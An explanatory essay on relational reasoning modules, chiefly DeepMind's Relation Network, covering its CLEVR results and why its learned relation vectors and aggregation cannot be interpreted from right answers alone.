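# Why learned relational reasoning modules resist semantic interpretation, and what that means for trusting them

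## How a relational reasoning module works

A relational reasoning module is a part of a neural network that compares the items in its input two at a time, combines the results of all the comparisons and computes an answer from the combination. Engineers add one when a task turns on how things stand to each other: whether two shapes are the same size, say, or whether a spring joins two balls. (A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, its weights, which a training procedure changes little by little until the outputs match known right answers.)

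Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, define a relation as a property between entities, such as "heavier than" or "distance from". Judging that a cup is the larger of two, for example, requires comparing both cups, whereas recognising a cup requires only that cup. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, argued from a review of the literature that the image networks of the time still struggled with relations, although they beat people at many recognition tasks.

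The best-known module of this kind is the Relation Network, from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, write it as

RN(O) = f( Σᵢ,ⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ) )

O is a set of objects, o₁ to oₙ. Each object is a list of numbers that represents one item in the input. The pair function g takes two objects and returns another list of numbers, the relation vector. Σ stands for pooling, in which the module adds the relation vectors of all pairs, position by position, into one pooled vector of the same length. The readout network f turns the pooled vector into an answer. Pooling and the readout network together make up the aggregating function. Both f and g are ordinary small networks whose weights come from training.

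The function g takes two objects because a relation depends on both. Raposo, Santoro and colleagues (2017), in *Discovering Objects and Their Relations from Entangled Scene Representations*, point out that an animal's size does not settle whether it is predator or prey unless one also knows the size of the other animal. Every pair goes through the same g, because a network that took in all n objects at once would have to learn the same comparison n² times, once for each place where a pair can appear. The module sums the outputs of g because a sum is the same in any order, and the objects in a scene have no natural order. The module has this structure built in, though Raposo and colleagues concede that a large enough plain network with enough data could in principle learn it.

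### One question, from picture to answer

The main test in 2017 was *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), a set of about a million questions about 100,000 computer-drawn scenes. Each scene shows three to ten solid shapes on a plain surface. The shapes are cubes, spheres and cylinders, in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The relations between them are exactly defined. Four are spatial (left, right, behind and in front), and the other is sharing an attribute such as colour. Each question has a short program that gives the right answer when run on the list of shapes in the scene.

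Santoro and colleagues give the example of asking whether a picture contains a rubber thing the same size as the yellow metal cylinder.

The input is a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, passes small filters over it in four layers. Each layer halves the width and height, leaving an 8 by 8 grid with 24 numbers in each cell. The module tags each cell with its position and treats it as an object, which makes 64 objects. *FigureNet* (2018), which applies a Relation Network to questions about charts, also has an 8 by 8 grid. The grid size depends on whether the network pads the picture's edges. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, rebuilt the network from scratch because DeepMind had not released its code. They left out the padding, which works out to a 7 by 7 grid.

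A second network reads the question word by word and condenses it into 128 numbers, the question vector. The module then forms all 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs of cells, including each cell with itself. Each pair gets a copy of the question vector, so g(oᵢ, oⱼ) becomes g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q). The pair function needs the question because it affects which relations are relevant. If a question concerns a large sphere, for example, the relations among the small cubes are probably irrelevant.

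The pair function has four layers of 256 units, so each relation vector has 256 numbers. Its last operation replaces negative values with zero, so the contributions of different pairs can add up in the sum but never cancel. Pooling adds the 4,096 vectors into one, reducing about a million numbers to 256. The three layers of the readout network turn these into a score for each possible answer. The output is the answer with the highest score, which here should be "yes" or "no".

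Training used 70,000 pictures and 699,989 questions with their right answers. After every batch of 64 questions, the procedure adjusted all the weights in the readout network, the pair function, the question reader and the image network in the direction that raised the right answers' scores. This was the only training signal the pair function received. Progress stopped after about 1.4 million of these steps.

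### The results of 2017

These numbers are history now, but they explain why the design caught on.

| Accuracy on CLEVR | All questions | Counting | Comparing attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6% | 86.7% | 96.0% |
| Best earlier published model | 68.5% | 52.2% | 52.3% |
| The same model, better tuned | 76.6% | 64.4% | 75.4% |
| Relation Network | 95.5% | 90.1% | 97.1% |

The figure for people comes from Johnson and colleagues, who gave 5,500 of the questions to three online workers each and took the majority answer. The Relation Network's 95.5% is usually compared with the earlier model's 68.5%. A fairer comparison is with the 76.6% that Santoro and colleagues got from the earlier model after tuning it themselves and training all its parts together, which still leaves a gap of 19 points. Another system of the time reached 96.9%, but it trained on the programs behind the questions,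 which the Relation Network did not use. The result also held up outside DeepMind, where a version rebuilt by Arras and colleagues scored 93.3% and was weakest at counting.

CLEVR does not sort its questions by whether they involve relations, so Santoro and colleagues built a simpler dataset, Sort-of-CLEVR, that does. Each picture shows six flat squares and circles, each in a different colour. Ten questions per picture concern one shape alone (is the blue one at the top or the bottom?) and ten concern its relations to the others (what shape is the one farthest from the gray one?). With the module, the network scored above 94% on both kinds. When a plain network of the same depth replaced the module, the score was as high on single shapes but got no higher than 63% on relations. On questions about the nearest or farthest shape it was 52.3%, roughly what guessing between square and circle would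 give. Santoro and colleagues suggest that networks without a relational part may be incapable of such tasks. One failed baseline is not enough to support that claim, which is also hard to reconcile with the earlier concession that a plain network could learn the task in principle.

The module also worked on inputs other than pictures. In bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of reasoning puzzle about short stories, each sentence became an object, and the network passed 18 of the 20 at the usual threshold of 95%. It failed the two kinds whose answers depend on two and on three supporting sentences, missing the threshold by 3.1 and 11.5 points respectively. The larger shortfall on three may arise because the pair function never receives three sentences at once, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this. In a simulation of ten balls on a table, some of them joined by invisible springs, the network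 identified every connection correctly in 93% of scenes. It counted the separate groups of connected balls correctly in 95%. A plain network of similar size did no better than chance on either task.

### What the design leaves open

CLEVR has a fixed set of objects and relations. Santoro and colleagues deliberately trained the Relation Network on images without giving it either. They write that the semantics of an object "need not be specified". A cell in the image network's output may represent a patch of background, a texture, one shape or pieces of several. They consider this a strength because the image network can learn to fill the cells with whatever helps.

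The grid's cells correspond only loosely to the things in the picture. In pictures of this type, the shapes together cover about 2,650 of the 16,384 pixels on average, or a sixth, according to outlines by Arras and colleagues. The rest is bare ground. Each cell's share of the picture is 256 pixels, while a small shape covers about 190 and a large one about 680. The filters also overlap, so a single cylinder can leave traces in several cells. In *Broadcasting Convolutional Network for Visual Relational Reasoning*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2017) criticize the grid for supplying an object at every position, whether or not anything is there. Their main concern is the amount of computation, which grows with the square of the number of objects. The extra objects also make the module hard to interpret, because most of the 4,096 "relations" are between patches that nobody has a name for.

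"Relation" is the label Santoro and colleagues give the output of g, whose job they describe as inferring how two objects are related, if at all. Training does not require that output to represent a relation. It rewards right answers, whether the vectors match a relation a person could name, such as "same size as", or nothing nameable, as long as the readout network can use them. DeepMind's *A neural approach to relational reasoning*, written for the general public, describes the module comparing a sphere with a cube and establishing that the sphere is bigger. The module may do this, but the 2017 experiments measured answers and did not check any relation vector against such a description.

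Relation vectors can lack known meanings even when the input objects have them. In one version of the CLEVR experiment, Santoro and colleagues replaced the image with a table that listed each object's coordinates, colour, material, size and shape, so every number in the input had a known meaning. The network reached 96.4% accuracy, but its relation vectors were still unlabelled. In the spring experiment, the training targets did label the relations, specifying whether each pair of balls was connected. But those labels applied to the final output, after the sum, so they did not determine what g had to return for a connected pair.

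### Graph networks and attention layers

Battaglia and colleagues describe the Relation Network as one member of a larger family, graph networks. In a graph, nodes represent objects and edges mark the pairs to compare. In their running example, the nodes are balls and the edges are springs. A learned pair function runs on each edge and returns a relation vector, often called a message. Each ball pools the messages from its own springs, and another learned function uses the total to update the ball's numbers, such as its position and velocity. Each repetition lets information travel one edge further. The Relation Network is the special case that puts an edge between every two objects, skips the updates to individual objects and pools all the messages into one answer. Battaglia and colleagues expect graph networks to be "more interpretable", since their nodes and edges often correspond to things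 people understand. This is fair for nodes and edges that come with the data, like atoms and chemical bonds, but it doesn't extend to the numbers inside a message. Battaglia and colleagues say only that these might correspond to forces or energies, and they grant that the cells of an image grid do not correspond directly to objects in the scene.

An attention layer, the main component of the Transformer design, gives each object a weighted average of vectors from all the objects. Gulcehre, Denil and colleagues (2018), in *Hyperbolic Attention Networks*, put it and the Relation Network into one formula:

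rᵢ = (1/Z) Σⱼ α(qᵢ, kⱼ) vᵢⱼ

Here α is a matching score for objects i and j, vᵢⱼ is the vector that passes from j to i, and Z is a scaling factor. The formula gives a Relation Network when α and Z are 1, vᵢⱼ is g(oᵢ, oⱼ), and the results for all i are added up and passed through f. A Transformer computes the score from two lists of numbers, a "query" from object i and a "key" from object j, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. It then takes the exponential and divides by Z, so the weights for each i sum to one. The vector depends only on j, so the comparison of two objects shrinks from 256 numbers to a single weight, which looks far easier to interpret. Gulcehre and colleagues, who also add learned weights to a Relation Network, propose interpreting each weight as the probability that an edge between the two objects belongs to the underlying "reasoning graph", but training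 does not enforce this interpretation. Some later designs return to richer representations of pairs. *Relational Attention* (2022), for example, gives every pair its own vector and updates it in each layer.

*Deep Neural Networks for Visual Reasoning* (2022) records that the original module, the Relation Network of 2017, spread first within computer vision, to tasks including object detection and action recognition. In 2025 and 2026, its relatives matter much more. Attention layers make up a large part of the language models whose designs are public, where the objects are words or fragments of words, and graph networks remain a common choice for molecules and physical simulations. The Relation Network has become a reference case, and it is still the easiest member of the family to analyze because it has one pair function, one sum and one readout network. *Visual question answering* (2025),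 a survey, credits it with better accuracy but says in passing that it extracts only superficial relationships.

### Semantics, and three questions to keep apart

An internal quantity has a semantics if a fixed rule links it to what it stands for, holds across inputs, and predicts what the module does. For example, if the 17th number of the relation vector measures how much larger the first object is than the second, it must do so for red cubes and blue cylinders alike, at the front and back of the scene. Raising the number by hand must also shift the answers to questions about size in the expected direction. A number that happens to be high in a few pictures with a big sphere has no semantics in this sense. The size column in the table of shapes has one because the people who made the table chose what the column stands for.

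Discussions of whether someone "understands" a module tend to confuse knowing which inputs mattered with knowing what the module did with them. Suppose the network answers "yes" to the question about the yellow cylinder. A heatmap, which shades each pixel by its share in the answer, might highlight the cylinder and a rubber cube. That would be useful, but it would not show what the module did with the two objects. It may have compared their sizes, or it may have used something correlated with size in these pictures.

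A semantic interpretation of the module says what its internal quantities stand for, and it needs evidence about the relation vectors and the pooled vector themselves. Reliability is a separate question. One can measure it without examining the module's internals, by counting correct answers on new pictures. The 95.5% accuracy figure comes from such a test, which used only pictures from the same generator as the training set.

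The name CLEVR partly refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Hans could give right answers without doing any arithmetic, as long as he could see those people. A module could just as well have the opposite problem, comparing sizes in a way that anyone can read off its relation vectors but still going wrong whenever one shape half hides another. Santoro and colleagues suspect that their module fails most in such cases.

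## Why the output of the pair function need not stand for a relation

Two relational reasoning modules can give the same answer to every possible question and still return different relation vectors. In *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2023) write that an ordinary network used as the pair function g could model relations, but nothing in the design constrains it to find meaningful ones, and it blends the features of the two objects without explicitly comparing them. They were arguing for a rival design, and their criticism concerns what the Relation Network permits, which may differ from what trained Relation Networks do.

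A module's relation vectors may have a clear meaning, but changing the pair function g, and adjusting the readout network f if necessary, may remove that meaning while leaving every answer the same. If it does, right answers alone could never have established the meaning. In technical terms, the meaning was not identifiable, because the module's input-output behaviour did not determine it, even allowing for harmless changes such as renaming or rescaling.

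### Mixing two relations

For example, a scene might contain two red cubes, a blue cube and a green sphere. For each pair, g returns two numbers. The first is 1 if the shapes match, the second is 1 if the colours match, and each is 0 otherwise. To keep the numbers small, we count each pair once and leave out pairs of an object with itself. The pooled vector is then (3, 1), because three pairs match in shape and one matches in colour.

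Multiplying every relation vector by the matrix A = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] turns (s, c) into (2s + c, s + c).

| Pair | Original g | Mixed, Ag |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube and red cube | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |
| First red cube and blue cube | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Second red cube and blue cube | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Sphere and any cube (three pairs) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Sum | (3, 1) | (7, 4) |

The new readout network begins by undoing the change. It subtracts the second number from the first, 7 − 4 = 3, and subtracts the first from twice the second, 8 − 7 = 1. From there it runs as before. This works in every scene, because multiplying each vector by A and then adding gives the same result as adding first:

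f(A⁻¹ Σ A g(oᵢ, oⱼ)) = f(Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ))

Any invertible matrix works, so there are infinitely many such versions of g. With 256 numbers per relation vector, each new number can be a weighted sum of all 256 old ones.

Mixing the numbers destroys no information, so someone with labelled pairs could still work out which combination of them gives "same shape". But the numbers no longer make sense individually. The first is now 1 when only the colours match, 2 when only the shapes match and 3 when both match. This rule is fixed, but it isn't a relation anyone has a name for.

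The readout network can always absorb A⁻¹ into its first layer, because that layer starts with a weighted sum. A pair function that ends in a weighted sum can absorb A in the same way. The 2017 pair function ends by replacing negative values with zero, so it would need an extra layer to apply this A exactly.

### Moving a score to the opposite order

The Relation Network applies g to both (a, b) and (b, a) and adds the results to the same sum. If we add to g a term h that changes sign when the objects are swapped, so that h(a, b) = −h(b, a), the two added terms cancel and the sum stays the same. The answer therefore depends only on the total g(a, b) + g(b, a), not on how g divides it between the two orders.

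Suppose a scene has a cube on the left and a sphere on the right, and the pair function g returns 1 when the first object is to the left of the second.

| Ordered pair | g | h | g + h |
|---|---|---|---|
| (cube, sphere) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (sphere, cube) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original function stands for "left of" and the new one for "right of", but both lead to the same answers. A function that returned ½ for both orders of a pair would also lead to those answers, though it would stand for neither relation.

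The added term may also depend on properties that have nothing to do with the relation. Suppose g marks every cube to the left of a sphere, so that f can count them. A suitable h leaves the mark on (cube, sphere) when the cube is red and moves it to (sphere, cube) when the cube is blue. Anyone who studied only the pairs with the cube first would conclude that the module detects only red cubes to the left of spheres, even though the count still includes the blue ones.

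Relation vectors in the 2017 module have no negative entries, which limits how the total can be divided between the two orders but does not fix the division. Any division works if both parts are zero or more, as they are in all the examples above.

The argument fails when each object has its own sum, as in most graph networks and in attention layers. The cube's sum includes only the pairs in which the cube comes first, and the sphere's sum works the same way. Adding h changes the two sums by opposite amounts, which do not cancel because the sums are separate. In the example with the colours, a blue cube to the left of a sphere would now receive 0, just as if there were no sphere, and the function that updates the cube could not correct for this. Similarly, the forces that two particles exert on each other are equal and opposite, so a single sum over all ordered pairs would always be zero,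 whereas separate sums preserve the force on each particle. Mixing remains possible with either a single sum or separate sums.

Baldassarre, Smith and colleagues (2020) met the problem of direction in practice in *Explanation-based Weakly-supervised Learning of Visual Relations with Graph Networks*. They trained a graph network to list the relations in a photograph, such as "hold" or "drive", using labels that named the relation but not who was holding what. Then they traced each prediction to the pair of objects that contributed most to it. The method could score "person hold pencil" and "pencil hold person" equally, and its highest-scoring predictions often included both "person drive car" and "car drive person". After they added simple statistics about which kinds of object usually come first, the top 50 predictions for a photograph included 43.0% of the true relations listed for it, up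 from 27.3%.

The network pooled all pairs by keeping the largest value in each position, so no terms could cancel. The direction of the relation was undetermined because the labels did not specify it and a maximum over all ordered pairs, like a sum, is the same whichever order of a pair produces the score.

### Numbers that the readout network ignores

The last and simplest change is to have g return a third number, such as the brightness of the first object, and have f multiply it by zero. A pooled vector of (3, 1, 17) then leads to the same answer as (3, 1). Someone who found brightness in the relation vectors would therefore be wrong to conclude that the module uses it.

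Looking for zero weights in the readout network f also does not settle whether it uses the brightness. The pair function could return the brightness twice, and f could add five times one copy and subtract five times the other, so that the two large weights cancel. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) lists such "zero groups" among the changes that leave a network's function unchanged.

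*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives a general test, which divides a network into a part that produces an internal representation and a part that turns it into an answer. A property of the representation is identifiable from behaviour exactly when it is the same in every permitted split that gives the same answers. "The first number is 1 for pairs of the same shape" fails this test because mixing the representation's numbers can make it false without changing the answers.

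The word "permitted" matters because a restriction on the design can rule out the troublesome alternatives. In one of Sevetlidis's examples, the second part must never send two different internal states to the same output. The representation then stays the same under a change to the input, such as a shift of the picture, exactly when the answers do. A sum over pairs breaks that condition, because scores of 1 and 0 for the two orders of a pair give the same total as scores of 0 and 1.

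### Undefined objects and changing questions

So far a and b have been a cube and a sphere. When the input is a picture, they are cells of a grid, and Santoro and colleagues leave open what a cell represents. A large shape in CLEVR has an area of more than two cells, so it covers at least three. Pairing the cells of two large shapes therefore gives at least nine pairs, or eighteen ordered pairs. The comparison of the shapes' sizes could be in any one of those relation vectors or spread over all of them, and only the sum would matter.

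Most relation vectors do not connect two shapes. Shapes cover only a sixth of a typical picture, so if every cell contained either only shape or only background, about one ordered pair in 36, or 114 of the 4,096, would join shape to shape. A relation such as "larger than" has no obvious meaning for the other pairs.

The image network's filters overlap, so it could also do some of the comparing before g receives anything. Barak and Loewenstein (2024), in *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning*, show that the image network and the pair function can divide the processing in very different ways. Their relation networks learned each puzzle from scratch. A puzzle had five images in which one feature, such as the size of the shapes, grew steadily, and the network had to pick the sixth image from four candidates. In one version, the image network reduced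 each image to a single number, and the pair function took the difference of two such numbers, added a constant and squared the result. This version chose correctly 58% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In another version, the image network consisted of fixed random filters, and a five-layer pair function did all the learning. It scored 59%, although the "relation" was a subtraction in the first version and five layers of learned weights in this one. Similar scores are weaker evidence than identical answers, so this is not a fourth proof, but researchers usually report only a score.

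The function g also receives the question along with each pair, so the same number in its output could be 1 for objects of the same size when the question concerns size, and 1 for objects of the same colour when it concerns colour. We can still describe such a number as showing whether the two objects match in whatever respect the question asks about, but that describes a role in answering questions rather than a particular relation. Someone who had tested the number only on questions about size would misread it on other questions.

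The relation vectors must contain some information that is not a relation between objects. In the 2017 design, f receives only the pooled vector. It must output "yes" for one question and "red" for another about the same picture, so g must pass on enough information about the question for f to produce different answers. The module also answers questions about a single shape, such as the colour of a sphere. Information from the picture reaches f only through g, so the relation vectors must also carry facts about single objects.

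Once f can distinguish the questions, even the mixing can vary between them. The pair function could apply A to its output when the question is about shape and leave the output unchanged when it is about colour, and f would then undo A only for shape questions.

### Does training choose the simple version?

One could object that these constructions are contrived, because training may favour simple solutions and "1 if the shapes match" looks simpler than 2s + c. Studies from 2025 and 2026 allow a partial check, but their evidence is indirect because none of the studies involved training a Relation Network.

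The reply depends on what "simple" means. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every optimal solution for networks with two layers of plain weighted sums. These networks allow mixing in its general form, with a matrix in one layer and its inverse in the next. Requiring low error on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs did not narrow the choice of internal representation, but requiring robustness to noise in the weights or the smallest possible weights did. Training methods often favour small weights, which supports the reply.

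Even the smallest weights fix the representation only up to rotation and reflection, and a rotation can still mix the two relations. Rotating by about 53 degrees turns (s, c) into (0.6s − 0.8c, 0.8s + 0.6c), which takes the pooled vector (3, 1) to (1, 3). Anyone reading the two numbers as counts would report one same-shape pair and three same-colour pairs, when there are three same-shape pairs and one same-colour pair. Rotations and reflections preserve the distances between relation vectors, so one could still learn which pairs the module treats alike.

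Real pair functions are nonlinear, which rules out most rotations but leaves other ways to change the representation without changing what the network computes. Braun and colleagues altered the weights of a network trained to recognise handwritten digits until its internal activity on 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing how it classified the training images. For networks with one nonlinear layer, Theiss and colleagues found that the changes they catalogued consist of adding, duplicating and rescaling features. The range of possible representations grows as the layer gets wider, up to a limit that does not depend on what the network computes. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights again leaves only one pattern of similarities between inputs. Theiss and colleagues also argue that hard tasks need not force networks towards one solution, because a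 network that grows with its task can keep just as many possible solutions.

Experiments can test whether ordinary training finds the tidy solution. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that draw the same image of a skull, one from an open-ended evolutionary search and the others from standard training. These networks take only a pixel's position as input, so a single picture can show a unit's entire behaviour. The evolved network represented different aspects of the image largely separately. The networks from standard training split single concepts into disconnected pieces and mixed them with other concepts, although a tidier solution existed. These are toy networks that each draw one image, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that all trained networks represent concepts this way.

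*Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses a closer analogue of the pair function, networks that take two elements of a mathematical group and return their product. (The rotations and flips of a square, for example, form a group in which the product of two moves is the move you get by doing one after the other.) Trained networks compute the product using a few of the group's "irreducible representations", the basic ways of writing its elements as matrices. Which ones they use varies with the random numbers that training starts from. The reply is half right here. The general method recurs, and knowing it explains a lot about these networks, but you still have to inspect a particular network to find out which representations it uses.

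Inspecting a trained network can also be ambiguous, even though its weights are fixed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to decide whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They found 85 different parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone, and each part had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a logic-gate circuit. In their wider tests, no network had exactly one such interpretation, and choosing the simplest or sparsest still left more than one. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four tasks, which is mildly encouraging for a module that must answer many types of question.

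Language models provide evidence on a larger scale. A common tool for reading them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. If the features were simply there to be found, two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts should find the same ones. Their agreement varies widely:

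| Study | Features in the list | Found again from another start |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* | 131,000 | 30% |
| Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | 16,384 | about 75% on average |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) | 512 | 91.8% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87.0% |
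| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54.5% |

The models and matching rules differ, so only the last three rows are directly comparable, and in those agreement falls as the list gets longer. Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2, also found that the recurring features account for most of what matters for the model's predictions. The other features did not recur individually, but together they spanned much the same region of the model's internal space each time. This looks like mixing in a real model, with the plane that contains s and c recurring while the axes within it change.

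Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) make the best case for the reply in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. They prove that internal representations are nearly the same in every ideal training run, up to rotations, reflections and shifts, if the overall input-output function is identifiable and the later part of the network barely distorts distances. Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, can then remove most of the remaining ambiguity by choosing axes along which the numbers vary independently.

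The sum in a Relation Network does not meet the theorem's condition on distances. Adding any vector to the relation vector for (a, b) and subtracting it from the one for (b, a) leaves the network's output unchanged. The theorem therefore offers little support for interpreting individual relation vectors, though it might still apply to the pooled vector if the readout network distorts distances little enough.

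Nelson and colleagues also distinguish representations that recur across training runs from those that match something real behind the data. A pair function could return the same first number from every random start, and that number could still be 2s + c.

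## What the aggregating function would need to have a meaning

The aggregating function (pooling plus the readout network f) could have a meaning even if the relation vectors it receives can't be interpreted. For example, if it always counts the pairs that match in shape, then counting those pairs is its meaning, however the pair function g encodes a match.

### Three aggregations with a clear meaning

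Counting is the simplest case. In the earlier scene of two red cubes, a blue cube and a green sphere, g could return 1 for each of the three pairs that match in shape and 0 for the other three. The sum is 3, and f only has to pass it on. (The 2017 module also takes both orders of each pair and pairs each object with itself. Its sum would be 2 × 3 + 4 = 10, so f would have to subtract the number of objects and halve the result.)

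The same g and sum also work for "at least one pair matches." The readout network returns 0 for a sum of 0 and 1 for any higher sum. Two units that replace negative values with zero are enough, because max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at every positive whole number.

The maximum is harder. Suppose g measures the distance v between two objects, and the question asks for the greatest distance. Adding the distances mixes the large ones with the small ones. In *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021) describe a solution in which g returns e^(av), where a is a large constant, and f takes the logarithm of the sum and divides it by a. The largest distance then dominates the sum, and the result exceeds the true maximum by at most log(m)/a, where m is the number of pairs. With a = 10, the error is at most 0.18 for six pairs and 0.83 for 4,096.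 A module built this way approximates the maximum, with an error that can grow as the scene contains more objects.

### A condition for "this module counts"

All three aggregations are commutative monoids. A commutative monoid is a set of values with a way of combining any two of them into one, where neither order nor grouping matters and combining a value with the neutral value leaves it unchanged. Whole numbers with addition form a commutative monoid, with 0 as the neutral value. So do "true" and "false" with "or", with "false" as the neutral value. Averaging does not qualify because grouping matters. Averaging 1 with 3 and then the result with 8 gives 5, but averaging 3 with 8 and then the result with 1 gives 3.25.

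Ong and Veličković (2022), in *Learnable Commutative Monoids for Graph Neural Networks*, use this idea to state exactly when a module with fixed pooling performs a given aggregation. They treat the pair function as two steps. The first determines an item, such as 1 for a match and 0 for no match, and the second is an encoding e that turns the item into the numbers to pool. The readout network likewise begins with a decoding d, which turns the pooled numbers into a value, and then does whatever else the answer requires. If ⊕ is the module's pooling and ∗ is the target way of combining items, the module performs the target aggregation when

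d(e(x₁) ⊕ … ⊕ e(xₙ)) = x₁ ∗ … ∗ xₙ

for every finite collection of items. Their Proposition 1 is that this holds if and only if the decoding meets two requirements:

- d(e(x)) = x for every item x, so decoding a single code gives back the item. In mathematical terms, d is a left inverse of e.
- d(a ⊕ b) = d(a) ∗ d(b) for all pooled values a and b that the encoding can produce. In other words, d preserves the combining operation, which makes it a homomorphism.

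The second requirement follows from splitting a collection in two. A module that is correct on every collection is correct on each part and on the whole, so decoding the combined pool must give the same value as decoding each part and combining the results.

A module can fail this test even if it answers every training question correctly. Suppose a readout network is trained on scenes with at most ten matching pairs, and it returns the sum up to 10 and 10 for anything higher. If two collections with six matches each are pooled, decoding them separately and adding gives 12, but decoding the combined total gives 10, so the module does not count. One such failure is enough to refute the claim that a module counts. Proof of the claim has to come from the weights, because the claim covers collections larger than any that anyone has tried, and no number of successful tests can establish it.

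A module of the 2017 type cannot compute some aggregations, whatever its weights. One is parity, which is whether the number of matches is odd or even. After a sum, the decoding would have to keep alternating between "even" and "odd" as the number of matches grows without limit. But a network of units that replace negative values with zero computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces, so past some number of matches its output follows a single straight line and can no longer alternate. Ong and Veličković trace the difficulty to the same cause, a decoding that must be periodic over an unbounded range. Such a module could still give the right parity for every scene in its training set.

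A module whose relation vectors mix two relations can still meet the condition, since d can undo the mixing after the sum. So "this module counts same-shape pairs" can be true even when no single number in a relation vector stands for "same shape".

### Finding the second-smallest number

Ong and Veličković tested how well models learn an aggregation that does not match the usual kinds of pooling. The task was to find the second-smallest number in a collection. A natural monoid for it keeps two numbers, the smallest and second-smallest so far. A single number x starts as (x, ∞). Combining two pairs means sorting their four numbers and keeping the two smallest. For the collection 7, 3, 9, 5, combining 7 with 3 gives (3, 7), combining 9 with 5 gives (5, 9), and combining those gives (3, 5). The answer is the second number, 5, and any other order or grouping gives the same result.

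No simple decoding recovers the second-smallest number from a sum or a maximum. Maximum pooling cannot compute it exactly, because repeating an element doesn't change the maximum. The collections {3, 5} and {3, 3, 5} produce the same pooled vector, but their second-smallest numbers are 5 and 3, respectively.

The networks trained on 65,536 random collections of 1 to 16 whole numbers from 0 to 255. Some pooled the numbers with a fixed operation, which was a sum, a maximum, or a combination of several kinds of pooling known as PNA. Others learned the combining operation. A recurrent network took the items one at a time and updated a running state. Another design merged items in pairs, then merged the results in pairs until one remained. Swapping the two inputs to a merge did not change its result, and a penalty during training pushed the network towards also ignoring how the items were grouped.

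| Pooling | Right answers, 1–16 numbers | 32 numbers | 200 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 84.5% | 26.1% | 4.5% |
| Maximum | 90.1% | 72.3% | 6.9% |
| PNA | 96.1% | 79.4% | 11.0% |
| Learned, one at a time | 99.6% | 99.8% | 91.2% |
| Learned, tournament with penalty | 99.7% | 99.7% | 82.2% |

The results for 32 numbers are slightly optimistic, because Ong and Veličković used collections of that size to choose which version of each network to keep. At 200 numbers, the fixed poolings did worse than a rule that always answers "1", which would be right about 28% of the time because the second-smallest of 200 such numbers is usually tiny. Repeats explain only part of the maximum's failure, since the smallest number occurs more than once in only about a third of collections that large.

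PNA best illustrates why fitting the training set proves so little. It reached about 99.7% on its training data, but fell to 96.1% on new collections of the same sizes and mostly failed on large ones, so it had not learned to find the second-smallest number.

Without the penalty, the tournament network broke the grouping rule. Its accuracy on 200 numbers was only 44.3% according to the table of results, or 28.7% according to the text. Its accuracy dropped suddenly at powers of two, where the tournament needs another round. If the learned operation had given the same result for every grouping, the arrangement of the rounds would have made no difference.

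This task was chosen to be hard for fixed pooling. On a set of graph problems that mostly suited PNA's ingredients, PNA had the best average score. The learned poolings did not pass the strict test, because it requires exact results at every size and 91.2% at 200 numbers is a good approximation.

### A sum can store the whole collection

Sum pooling failed even though the sum contained enough information. Suppose pairs come in three types: same shape only, same colour only, and both. The pair function g assigns them the codes 1, 100 and 10,000. If the sum is 20,103, the scene has three pairs of the first type, one of the second and two of the third. As long as there are fewer than 100 pairs of each type, f can recover all three counts and compute the answer to any question about them.

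The pooled number here has a clear meaning as an inventory of pairs, but it explains very little about the answer, because f alone computes whether one type outnumbers another or whether a count is odd.

Types can also be much finer. If each type is a full description of two objects, g compares nothing and f receives a list of descriptions. The pair function g can even ignore its second object and return a code for the first alone, so that the relation vectors contain no relations and f does all the comparing. This special case is Deep Sets, a design Zaheer and colleagues introduced in 2017 that adds up codes of single objects. Wagstaff and colleagues point out that its readout network has to learn any relational reasoning from scratch, which may make training harder. A Relation Network has the easier option of comparing objects in g, but correct answers alone don't show whether it does so.

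*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this. If all the possible items can be listed and collections have a maximum size, some encoding of the items gives every collection a different sum. A suitable readout can then compute any function of the collection from that sum.

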